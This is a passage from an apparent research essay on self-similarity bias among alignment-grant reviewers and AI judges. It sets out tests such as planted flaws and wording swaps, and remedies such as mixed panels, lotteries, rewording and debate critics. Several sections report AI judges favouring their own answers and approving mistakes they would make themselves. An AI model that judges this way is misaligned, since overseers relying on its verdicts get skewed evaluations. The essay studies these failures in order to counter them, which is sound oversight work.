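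The automated researchers at Anthropic produced suitable material, because they wrote up each training method before testing it. The tester would need write-ups of both failed and successful methods, and judges who don't already know the results. For the same reason, *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* used papers from 2004 to 2007, which trainee doctors were unlikely to have read. Alignment research is too recent for that, so unpublished results would be safer.

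The weakness of this test for alignment is that most known results are benchmark scores on current models. A judge who trusts a benchmark and one who distrusts it may predict the score equally well, so the test would miss their most important disagreement, which is about what the score implies for a more capable system.

A funder can also record what becomes of the proposals it judges. It needs outcomes for rejected work too. It could get these by funding a random sample of rejected proposals or by following the applicants' later papers, as Li did for medical research. But this takes years, and citations are a weak measure of quality in such a small field. Outcomes are also missing where they would be most useful, because alignment researchers can't safely wait for a dangerous system to expose a mistake, as Bowkis and colleagues argue.

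### Changing only the wording

Judges may favour a proposal because it is written in familiar language. To check for this, the tester writes two descriptions of the same project, each in the vocabulary of a different school of thought. One might present a monitoring system as a protocol that must withstand an adversary, and the other as a classifier that must perform well on unseen attacks. Both must propose the same work, make the same claims and be about equally long and detailed.

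To make sure that a planted flaw altered the experiment, Ebadian and colleagues rejected any pair of descriptions that a single implementation could satisfy. A wording test should do the opposite and keep only those pairs. An engineer from each school could read both versions and confirm that they would build the same thing from either.

Each judge reads one version, chosen at random, and the tester compares scores from judges of the same school. With one judge per version and the same error as before, detecting a difference of 0.2 points again takes about 250 pairs of scores. Ten pairs of judges could read each of 25 projects, but the result would then depend more on which projects the tester picked.

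If judges prefer their own school's vocabulary, it may be because they understand it better. Asking judges a few factual questions about the proposal would help to check this. The wording test can't detect shared error in the method, because both versions use the same method.

### Adapting the test for an AI judge

For an AI judge, model families can replace schools. Each family's judge scores proposals written by every family, and the tester compares its verdicts with the other judges' verdicts on the same proposals. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simple version of this comparison, subtracting the average win rate that other judges give a family from the win rate its own judge gives it. The difference was +3.8 percentage points for Gemma, +2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen. Testers should report each family separately, because the average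 of about +1.2 hides the negative result for Qwen.

A wording test is easier with an AI judge than with a person, because the AI can score each version in a separate session without remembering the other. If a language model rewrites the proposals, it should rewrite both versions, or one of them will carry more of its style. Swapping only the names of the supposed authors tests much less, because a judge can pass that test and still favour its own work. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), researchers relabelled cybersecurity plans so that, for example, ChatGPT's appeared to be Claude's. Across 108 comparisons, the average score that four AI judges gave to plans carrying their own name didn't change. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, hiding the authors' names removed only about 8% of the judges' preference for their own answers.

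Planted flaws also work for testing AI judges. The tester plants equivalent flaws in proposals by the judge's own model and by other models, then compares how often the judge approves each group. This follows the same logic as the matched answers of Roytburg and colleagues. The judge should see proposals as it would in practice, because Ebadian and colleagues found that models were 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when they scored proposals one at a time than when they compared a sound version with a flawed one.

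A hundred runs of one model are not equivalent to a hundred independent judges. When Litvak ran the same models on the same papers three times, the extra runs found no additional errors. More runs reduce random variation in the scores, but testing whether the result holds for AI judges more widely requires other models.

### How the test can mislead

A tester who defines the schools after seeing the scores can almost always find a grouping that looks biased. Testing even four independent measures of similarity at the 5% level would give a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice the measures overlap, which lowers that chance, but every choice about cut-offs or which proposals to exclude raises it.

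The way proposals are assigned to judges can also create a false effect. If judges choose what to read, lenient judges may happen to choose work from their own school. Stelmakh and colleagues showed in simulations that software that matches reviewers to papers by similarity can cause related problems. Drawing judges at random within each school avoids these problems, but some proposals will then go to people who know little about the topic. If judges from the other school are also less expert, the test can't separate the effect of school from that of expertise, so the two groups should have similar experience of the topic.

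Judges who guess the test's purpose may mark down proposals from their own school to look fair, or search unusually hard for mistakes. Ebadian and colleagues found that AI models identified the flawed proposal more often after being told that one of the two contained a flaw. A funder can tell judges at the start of the year that some rounds will include test proposals, without saying which rounds, and remove those proposals before making awards.

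Test material can go unnoticed in a real selection round. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the selection for Anthropic's research fellowship without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody recognised either as AI-written. Altered versions of published work are easier to detect. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tests AI reviewers with planted contradictions, acknowledges that a reviewer could find the original online and compare the two.

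Flaws that are too easy will hide a real difference, because everyone catches them. Litvak discarded a first set for this reason, and made harder flaws partly by deleting information. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. But a set of only hard flaws can include some that are hard to find because they aren't really flaws. When Ebadian and colleagues had people check a sample, the reviewers accepted 93% of the flaws that at least two of three leading models had caught, but only 66% of those that all three had missed.

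Equal numbers of people from each school should try to find the flaws before the test. If only experimenters do this and the tester drops every flaw they catch, the remaining flaws will be ones that experimenters tend to miss. The test would then show a blind spot among experimenters that came from how the flaws were selected.

Publishing which judges belong to which school could also help an organiser assemble a panel that favours one school. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns of a similar risk with AI judges, whose origins someone could use to assemble a panel that favours one model family. The staff who assign proposals should therefore follow a fixed random procedure.

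### Reading the results

A panel can have a blind spot without favouring its own school on average, because judges may be stricter with familiar work in other ways. The tester should therefore read the scores together with the results on planted flaws. Even an estimated effect of zero would not rule out effects large enough to change who wins. With 101 proposals and the error assumed above, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.22 to +0.22.

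| Result | Most likely explanation | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Own-school scores are higher, with no evidence of who is right | Verdicts depend on which school reads the proposal | Balancing the schools in each assignment, but not accusing either of bias |
| Own-school scores are higher, and own-school judges miss more assumption flaws but not more ordinary ones | Shared error | Requiring a judge from another school wherever that assumption matters |
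| Own-school scores are higher, and own-school judges notice the same flaws but take off fewer points | Taste | Changing how judges turn objections into scores |
| Own-school scores are higher, and own-school judges catch more flaws and predict hidden results better | Better information | Keeping those judges and finding equal expertise for other fields |
| Own-school scores are lower, and own-school judges catch more flaws without more false alarms | Justified severity | Leaving their scores alone |
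| Own-school scores are lower, and own-school judges raise more false alarms without catching more flaws | Rivalry, or standards that are too strict | Checking their objections before rejecting a proposal |
| Average scores don't differ, but own-school judges miss more assumption flaws | Shared error, offset by strictness elsewhere | Treating the blind spot as real despite the equal scores |
| Scores change with the wording alone | Taste for familiar language, or easier understanding of it | Testing comprehension, then standardising how applicants describe their work |
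| No difference on any test, with narrow intervals | Little bias between these schools on these proposals | Keeping the present process, while remembering that both schools may share an error |
| No difference on any test, with wide intervals | Too little data | Adding further rounds before drawing a conclusion |

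## Ways to reduce the bias and what each one costs

Each remedy works against only some kinds of self-similarity bias, so a funder should first use tests like those above to find out which kind it has. Most evidence on the remedies comes from journals, small research grants and AI benchmarks, and none of the trials measured self-similarity bias on an alignment panel.

### Excluding close colleagues

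A conflict-of-interest rule stops judges from scoring work by co-authors, current colleagues or former students. It prevents bias from loyalty and the exchange of favours, but has less effect on bias from shared assumptions. At *PLOS ONE*, a ban on reviewing co-authors' manuscripts would still have allowed reviews by co-authors of co-authors, who also gave higher scores than more distant reviewers did.

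Excluding reviewers who are close to the work also removes knowledge, because they can be better informed as well as more biased, as Li found for medical grants. The loss could be larger in alignment, where only a few people may understand a new protocol well and many of them have worked together.

A panel that excludes an author's close colleagues from scoring and discussion can keep some of their knowledge by letting them answer factual questions in writing. They can still slant their answers, but the judges can check specific claims. Exclusion makes the most sense when judges give higher scores to their co-authors' proposals but not to proposals that share their assumptions.

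### Hiding authors' names

Hiding names should reduce favours to friends and deference to famous researchers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of randomised trials at medical journals, combines six trials of hiding names. Three of them, with 1,024 manuscripts, measured the quality of the reviewers' reports. Quality was 0.12 standard deviations higher with names hidden, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.36, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative.

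The other three trials, with 564 manuscripts, measured how often reviewers recommended rejection. Hiding names multiplied the odds of rejection by 0.77, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.50. If reviewers normally recommend rejecting half of manuscripts, hiding names would lower that to about 43%, but anything from 28% to 60% would fit the data.

These averages are also a poor measure of favouritism. If hiding names led to fewer acceptances for well-connected authors and equally many more for outsiders, the overall rejection rate would not change. A better trial would compare the effect of hiding names on authors with and without ties to the reviewer. *The present and future of peer review* explains that such trials are hard to run because journals must agree to assign submissions at random, and people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently.

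Removing names also hides only a small part of what identifies a school of thought. Alignment researchers can tell roughly where a proposal comes from if it opens with a debate protocol and a complexity proof, and its references and vocabulary are similarly revealing. Blinding doesn't change whether a judge shares the proposal's assumptions.

Hiding names has another drawback for grants, because funders often need to know whether a team can do the work. UK AISI, for example, scores the team's capability. Judges could score the idea before the funder reveals the names, and the funder could then record any change in the score. This is worth doing where reputation or friendship affects scores, and it takes little effort if applicants can easily remove identifying details.

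Panels can also hide reviewers' names from each other. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*, randomly assigned reviewers and papers at a 2022 machine-learning conference to anonymous or named discussions. Hiding names addresses a different problem, deference to senior colleagues on the panel. It might stop one prominent member from spreading a school's view to the rest, but it would not help if they all held that view already.

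### Why extra judges add less than they seem to

Adding judges is an obvious way to dilute one person's bias, but it helps much less if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose every judge's score contains an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in the average of *n* scores is

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With independent judges, it would be σ² divided by their number. The panel is therefore as accurate as this many independent judges:

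effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent judges. Adding more judges raises this number towards a limit of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so the limit here is two.

| Correlation between errors | 2 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
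| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

Two judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. A funder that can pay for only a few reviews should therefore look for reviewers who make different errors before paying for more reviewers.

Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten open-weight AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agree. It is safer to count each pair of answers once, because treating the ten judges' votes on 100 pairs as 1,000 independent observations makes confidence intervals too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

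In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation was 0.391. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

The formula can still make a panel look safer than it is, because it uses one average correlation for all proposals. Judges may disagree about most work but all miss a flaw that follows from an assumption they share. The panel is then no better than a single judge at catching that flaw, even if the average correlation is low.

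### Seating judges from several schools of thought

A mixed panel is the most direct remedy for shared error. In the earlier worked example, a judge caught 40% of the fatal flaws in familiar work and 80% of those in other work. A second judge who missed the same flaws would add nothing. If the second judge came from the other school, the pair would catch at least 80% of the flaws in the work familiar to the first judge, and 88% if their misses were independent.

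These figures assume that one objection is enough to reject a proposal, but that rule can also exclude sound work. Suppose each judge rejects a third of the sound work from the other school because it looks strange. Every proposal is unfamiliar to one of the two judges, so the panel would favour neither school but would reject a third of the sound work from each.

A panel can require judges to name any flaw they see and ask a colleague from the other school of thought to check it. Checking a specific objection is usually easier than finding it. If the objection holds up, the panel rejects the proposal regardless of its scores; otherwise, it ignores the objection. Averaging the two judges' scores would be quicker, but a friendly judge's high score could then outweigh a correct and fatal objection.

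Mixed panels also take more recruiting, and discussions will be slower when judges disagree about what counts as evidence. Judges from the other school need to know the topic well enough to understand the work. They won't catch an assumption that every school in the field shares, so a panel may need someone from a neighbouring discipline. The case for mixed panels depends on this reasoning and on experiments with AI judges, since the trials above tested other measures. The case is strongest where own-school judges have missed planted flaws that outsiders caught.

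### Writing down the criteria

Written criteria work best against taste, where judges see a weakness in familiar work but forgive it. The critic of AI safety funders had previously run grant competitions for homeless services in the United States. A programme in those competitions could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. A judge could favour a programme on those points only by misreporting something that others could count.

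Alignment proposals offer fewer things to count, but a funder can still set a fixed penalty for a known weakness. For example, a proposal might lose two points if its honesty test gives the model clear signs that it is being tested. Judges who notice the problem must then deduct the same amount no matter who wrote the proposal. A criterion such as "sound methodology" would still let them choose how much to deduct.

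Criteria do little to correct errors that judges share, and can even make them permanent. If experimenters write a rule that rewards improvement on an established benchmark, theorists will lose points every round without any judge making a biased decision. People from each school of thought should review the criteria before they are used. A funder can also ask every applicant which assumption would do the most damage to the project if it failed, and how they would find out that it had. This at least gives the judges a question they might not have thought of.

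The other drawback is that people can game the score. If judges can overrule the total score in writing, as the critic proposed, the record will also show whether these exceptions mostly benefit one school of thought.

### Drawing lots among good proposals

In a partial lottery, judges decide which proposals are good enough, and the funder draws the winners at random from those. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council among the funders that have used this design. The draw removes bias from the choice among qualifying proposals, but not from the judges' decision about which proposals qualify.

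In the worked example, the judge passed 42 proposals that shared its assumption and 34 that didn't. If the funder had money for 20 and drew lots, about 11 winners would share the assumption. If it funded the top 20 from a ranking in which the judge's taste put familiar work first, all 20 might share it. The lottery would greatly reduce the effect of the judge's taste on which proposals get funded. But it would not correct the blind spot that let flawed work pass, and on average about four of the 20 winners would still be fatally flawed.

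The best-known trial began in 2022, when the British Academy introduced a lottery for its £10,000 grants in the humanities and social sciences. The Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported early signs of more variety in the winners' ethnicity and institutions. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that, after four rounds, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, and rejected applicants accepted the result more readily.

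The random draw itself may not explain the change in winners. Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky dip for research funding* reports that two independent researchers, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke, analysed earlier rounds and found that a random draw would have made no difference to awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or geography. The lottery may have changed the winners mainly by encouraging different people to apply. Comparing rounds before and after the lottery began also can't rule out other causes.

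A German programme held its lottery before peer review instead of after. A study cited in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) found that this was associated with a higher share of women and a lower estimated economic cost. Neither the British nor the German results concern schools of thought. But if applicants from a neglected school have stopped applying because they expect to lose, a lottery might bring some of them back.

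Lotteries can also save effort. British Academy officials wanted to reduce the burden on assessors, because the scheme received far more applications than it could fund. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) models the burden on applicants mathematically. In the model, the return on an applicant's work in an ordinary competition falls as the funder accepts a smaller share of proposals, while in a partial lottery it depends only on the share that enters the draw. A lottery among the top 45% of proposals is therefore as efficient in the model as a competition that funds 45%, even if the lottery funds far fewer.

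A lottery can pick a weaker proposal over a clearly stronger one. A funder can make this less likely by funding the clear winners outright and drawing lots only among proposals the judges can't rank. In alignment that group may be large. The researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues agreed barely more often than chance on which proposal was better, so a draw would have discarded little reliable information.

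A lottery also helps a funder test its judges. Chance decides which qualifying proposals win, so the losers are a fair comparison group. Following both groups would show what the money achieved and how good the unfunded work turned out to be.

### Several independent funders

A second funder with different assumptions gives researchers another chance when the first one misjudges them. It also weakens the loop in which researchers from one school of thought win funding and then judge the next round of proposals. A project needs only one funder's approval to continue, whereas a single veto on a mixed panel can stop it.

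Suppose the two judges from the earlier example run separate funds. Each accepts all the sound work from its own school and rejects a third of the sound work from the other school. Their decisions on flawed work are independent.

| Arrangement | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| One panel, either judge can veto | 67% | 12% |
| Two funds, either can approve | 100% | 68% |

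Separate funds therefore protect unusual ideas better than a mixed panel with a veto does, but they stop fewer bad ones. A funder of early research may prefer to take more chances, because a flawed project usually wastes only money and time. An overall safety assessment calls for more caution, because one mistaken approval might lead to the release of a dangerous system.

More funders also means that researchers write more applications and reviewers assess the same work more often. The benefit disappears if the funders rely on the same advisers or copy one another's decisions. Independence matters most where people who share one outlook control most of the money or the first round of selection.

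### Rewording text for an AI judge

Some remedies are practical with AI judges but not with people. If a judge favours its own answers because it recognises them, rewording the answers might reduce the bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested this with questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each model picked one of four options and explained its choice. Judges then compared their own answers with those of other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers dropped any verdict that changed with the order.

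DeepSeek-V3, the strongest judge in the main experiment, gave its own answers a win rate of 73%, but the correct rate according to the answer key was 66%. When a judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, judges that recognised their own answer were more likely to choose it (correlation 0.63).

A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges became better at rejecting their own mistakes, including four that the researchers added as a further check.

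| Judge | Own wrong answer rejected, original wording | Own wrong answer rejected, two words changed | Change in overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −0.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | +2.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | +2.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | +0.1 |

The edits don't seem to have worked by making the answers worse. Thirty people compared original and edited versions of 500 answers and found no difference in quality, and the edits affected judges much less when another model had written the answer. But the improvement is small. Three of the four judges in the table still chose their own wrong answer about two times in three. The judges would probably have made some of those errors whoever wrote the wrong answer, so the figures don't show how much self-preference remained.

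Rewording can also make a judge reject its own good answers. DeepSeek-V3's overall accuracy fell by 2.8%, even though it rejected more of its own bad answers. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges.

When Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style, the judges recognised their own answers more often and favoured their own mistakes more. Mahbub and Feng had expected this more thorough rewrite to work better. With the differences in style gone, the judges seem to have relied on content, choosing the answer they agreed with. Mahbub and Feng call this "shared belief", and rewording can't remove it without changing what the answer claims.

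A separate test on programming problems gave similar results for small changes. When another model rewrote the code in a different style without changing its output, judges generally became more accurate on the problems they had got wrong. Against GPT-4o's solutions, for instance, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 39% to 50%, but Llama 3.1 70B's stayed at 37%.

Rewording takes little effort, but it can change the meaning of an alignment proposal, where ordinary words often have technical meanings. Replacing "stable" with "steady" in the prover-estimator debate paper could make a precise condition vague. A tester should leave defined terms unchanged and have someone check a sample of the edits. Rewording helps when a judge favours its own style, but not when the judge shares the author's mistake.

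### Mixed, weighted and unanimous AI panels

The simplest protection against self-preference is to keep a model from judging its own output. Using judges from other companies also avoids some of the resemblance between related models. On one dataset, Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation between judges' errors was 0.19 higher within a model family than across families. Yet the ten judges on that dataset were still equivalent to only 3.4 independent ones. Changing the prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors either.

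A mixed panel may also have to include weaker judges. If the best model makes 5% errors and the only model from another family makes 25%, giving them equal votes could do more harm than the shared errors would. One answer is to weight the votes. Kuai and colleagues start with each judge's accuracy on questions with known answers. They then reduce its weight if it tends to make the same mistakes as the other judges or as the model under evaluation. The weight is proportional to

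q^κ × exp(−η₁R − η₂T)

where q is the judge's accuracy, R is its average dependence on the other judges and T is its dependence on the model under evaluation. The constants κ, η₁ and η₂ control how much each of these matters. For example, if two judges differ only in T, with values of 0.2 and 0.8, and η₂ is 1, they get 65% and 35% of the vote.

With three judges, these weights raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a simple majority. But weighting by accuracy alone did almost as well, so nearly all of the gain came from giving more weight to the more accurate judges. Both methods need questions with known answers to set the weights. For alignment proposals, such questions will mostly cover things like code errors and missing controls, and accuracy on those may not show which judges to trust on a disputed assumption.

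Requiring unanimity is a stricter approach. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested it on 492 database queries written by six open models. They determined which queries were correct by running each one on ten databases and comparing the results with those of a human-written query. The same six models served as judges, grouped into all 63 possible panels, and a panel accepted a query only if every member approved it.

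Some judges working alone accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. Pairs and groups of three did slightly better, but even the best of them could accept more than half of the incorrect queries. Panels of four or five judges accepted far fewer incorrect queries but also rejected more correct ones.

Requiring judges to approve work unanimously helps less when they make the same errors. Suppose each of five judges approves 95% of correct work and 50% of incorrect work. If they decide independently, all five will approve 77% of the correct work and only 3% of the incorrect work. If they always agree, the figures remain 95% and 50%, the same as for a single judge.

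The choice of panel members also mattered in the experiment. Panels with the two GPT-OSS models were often among the best of their size, and panels with weaker models were often among the worst. Ullah and Serwadda found that some models judged their own queries well, while a weaker one could barely tell its correct queries from its incorrect ones. A funder should therefore test the exact panel it plans to use, on work by the model it expects to judge. Requiring unanimity is reasonable when a wrong approval is much worse than a delay and people can review what the panel rejects.

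### Correcting the scores afterwards

Statistical correction adjusts the judges' verdicts without changing the judges. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this with chess-style ratings, in which an unexpected win raises a contestant's rating more than an expected one. Ten models answered the same prompts and judged one another's answers. Before correction, judges rated their own answers from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges.

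The method trains a small neural network to set how much each comparison changes the ratings. The network's inputs include how closely each of the two answers resembles the one the judge would give, a possible sign of self-preference. The network learns to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges, without using any correct verdicts.

On 100 new prompts, the correction reduced the spread between judges by 63.4%. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and human preferences rose from 0.651 to 0.812, and the range of self-ratings narrowed to between 15% below and 4% above the others' average. However, averaging the ten judges' uncorrected ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so someone who has all ten sets of ratings should probably average them. The correction may be more useful later, when someone can use only one judge, because the trained network can adjust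 that judge's ratings without needing the others'.

Agreement between judges can also rise while accuracy falls. When Zhang and colleagues removed information about the judge's own answer, the spread fell even further, by 66.2%, but the correlation with human preferences dropped to 0.510. They call this a "false consensus". They acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, the method may strengthen it, because the average used as its target contains the same bias.

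Correcting judges' scores towards the average is unsuitable for alignment proposals when the judges share an error. If one judge in ten noticed a flaw, the correction would pull that judge's score towards those of the nine who missed it. The method works better when judges' personal preferences differ and partly cancel out. A funder should check it against known verdicts before using it.

### Putting a critic before the judge

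A debate gives the judge a reason to look for a correct objection, which an average can hide. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a simple form of debate on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard from the proposer alone.

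The researchers scored the judge using macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-OSS 20B | Programming | +1.4 |
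| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that benefited, the share of incorrect answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument without testing it. In a sample of GPT-OSS 20B's correct verdicts, the model had checked the answer itself 82% of the time with only a proposer, but 31% of the time in a debate. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

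Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. One independent critique therefore provides most of the benefit and takes less work than a full debate.

The experiment provides less evidence about self-similarity bias, because the same model played proposer and critic in every pair, and the judge came from the same developer. A critic that shares the proposer's assumption may agree with the proposer, so the judge sees two confident endorsements. On the logic puzzles, most of the judges' mistakes came from accepting the proposer's framing of the problem. Alignment proposals may be more vulnerable, because no program can run them and show that both sides were wrong.

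A funder could reduce this risk by choosing a critic from another school or model family and asking it to attack the proposal's main assumption before the details. With human reviewers, the funder can simply assign one to write the strongest objection. The funder should first plant flaws in some proposals to check that the critic finds errors the judge misses and that the judge investigates them. Nobody has yet shown that the gains on programming and logic carry over to open-ended research proposals.

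### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on which bias the tests reveal and on whether a wrong approval or a wrong rejection would do more damage. Remedies can also interfere with each other. For example, excluding insiders makes it harder to find a critic who understands the work, and averaging scores can undo the benefit of including a reviewer from another school of thought.

| What the tests show | What to try first | Main cost | What is unlikely to help |
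|---|---|---|---|
| Judges favour co-authors and colleagues | Take away their vote but let them answer factual questions | Some lost expertise | More judges from the same network |
| Judges see flaws in familiar work but forgive them | Fixed penalties for specific flaws | Gaming, and rules that go out of date | Extra expertise |
| Judges miss flaws that follow from their school's assumptions | A judge or critic from another school, whose objections the panel must check | Harder recruitment and slower decisions | Hiding names |
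| Judges can't reliably rank the proposals near the cut-off | A lottery among those proposals | Some better proposals lose | Finer scoring scales |
| One outlook controls most of the money | Separate funders with their own judges | Repeated reviews and more flawed projects | A lottery whose entry standard the same judges set |
| Judges know their own field better | Equal expertise for the other fields | Recruitment | Excluding insiders |
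| An AI judge favours its own output | A judge from another family, or small changes of wording if that is impossible | A possibly weaker judge, or altered technical terms | Having the judge paraphrase the rival's work |
| An AI judge approves mistakes it would make itself | Checks against known answers, then a critic that has caught such mistakes in tests | Test material and human time | More models with the same blind spot |
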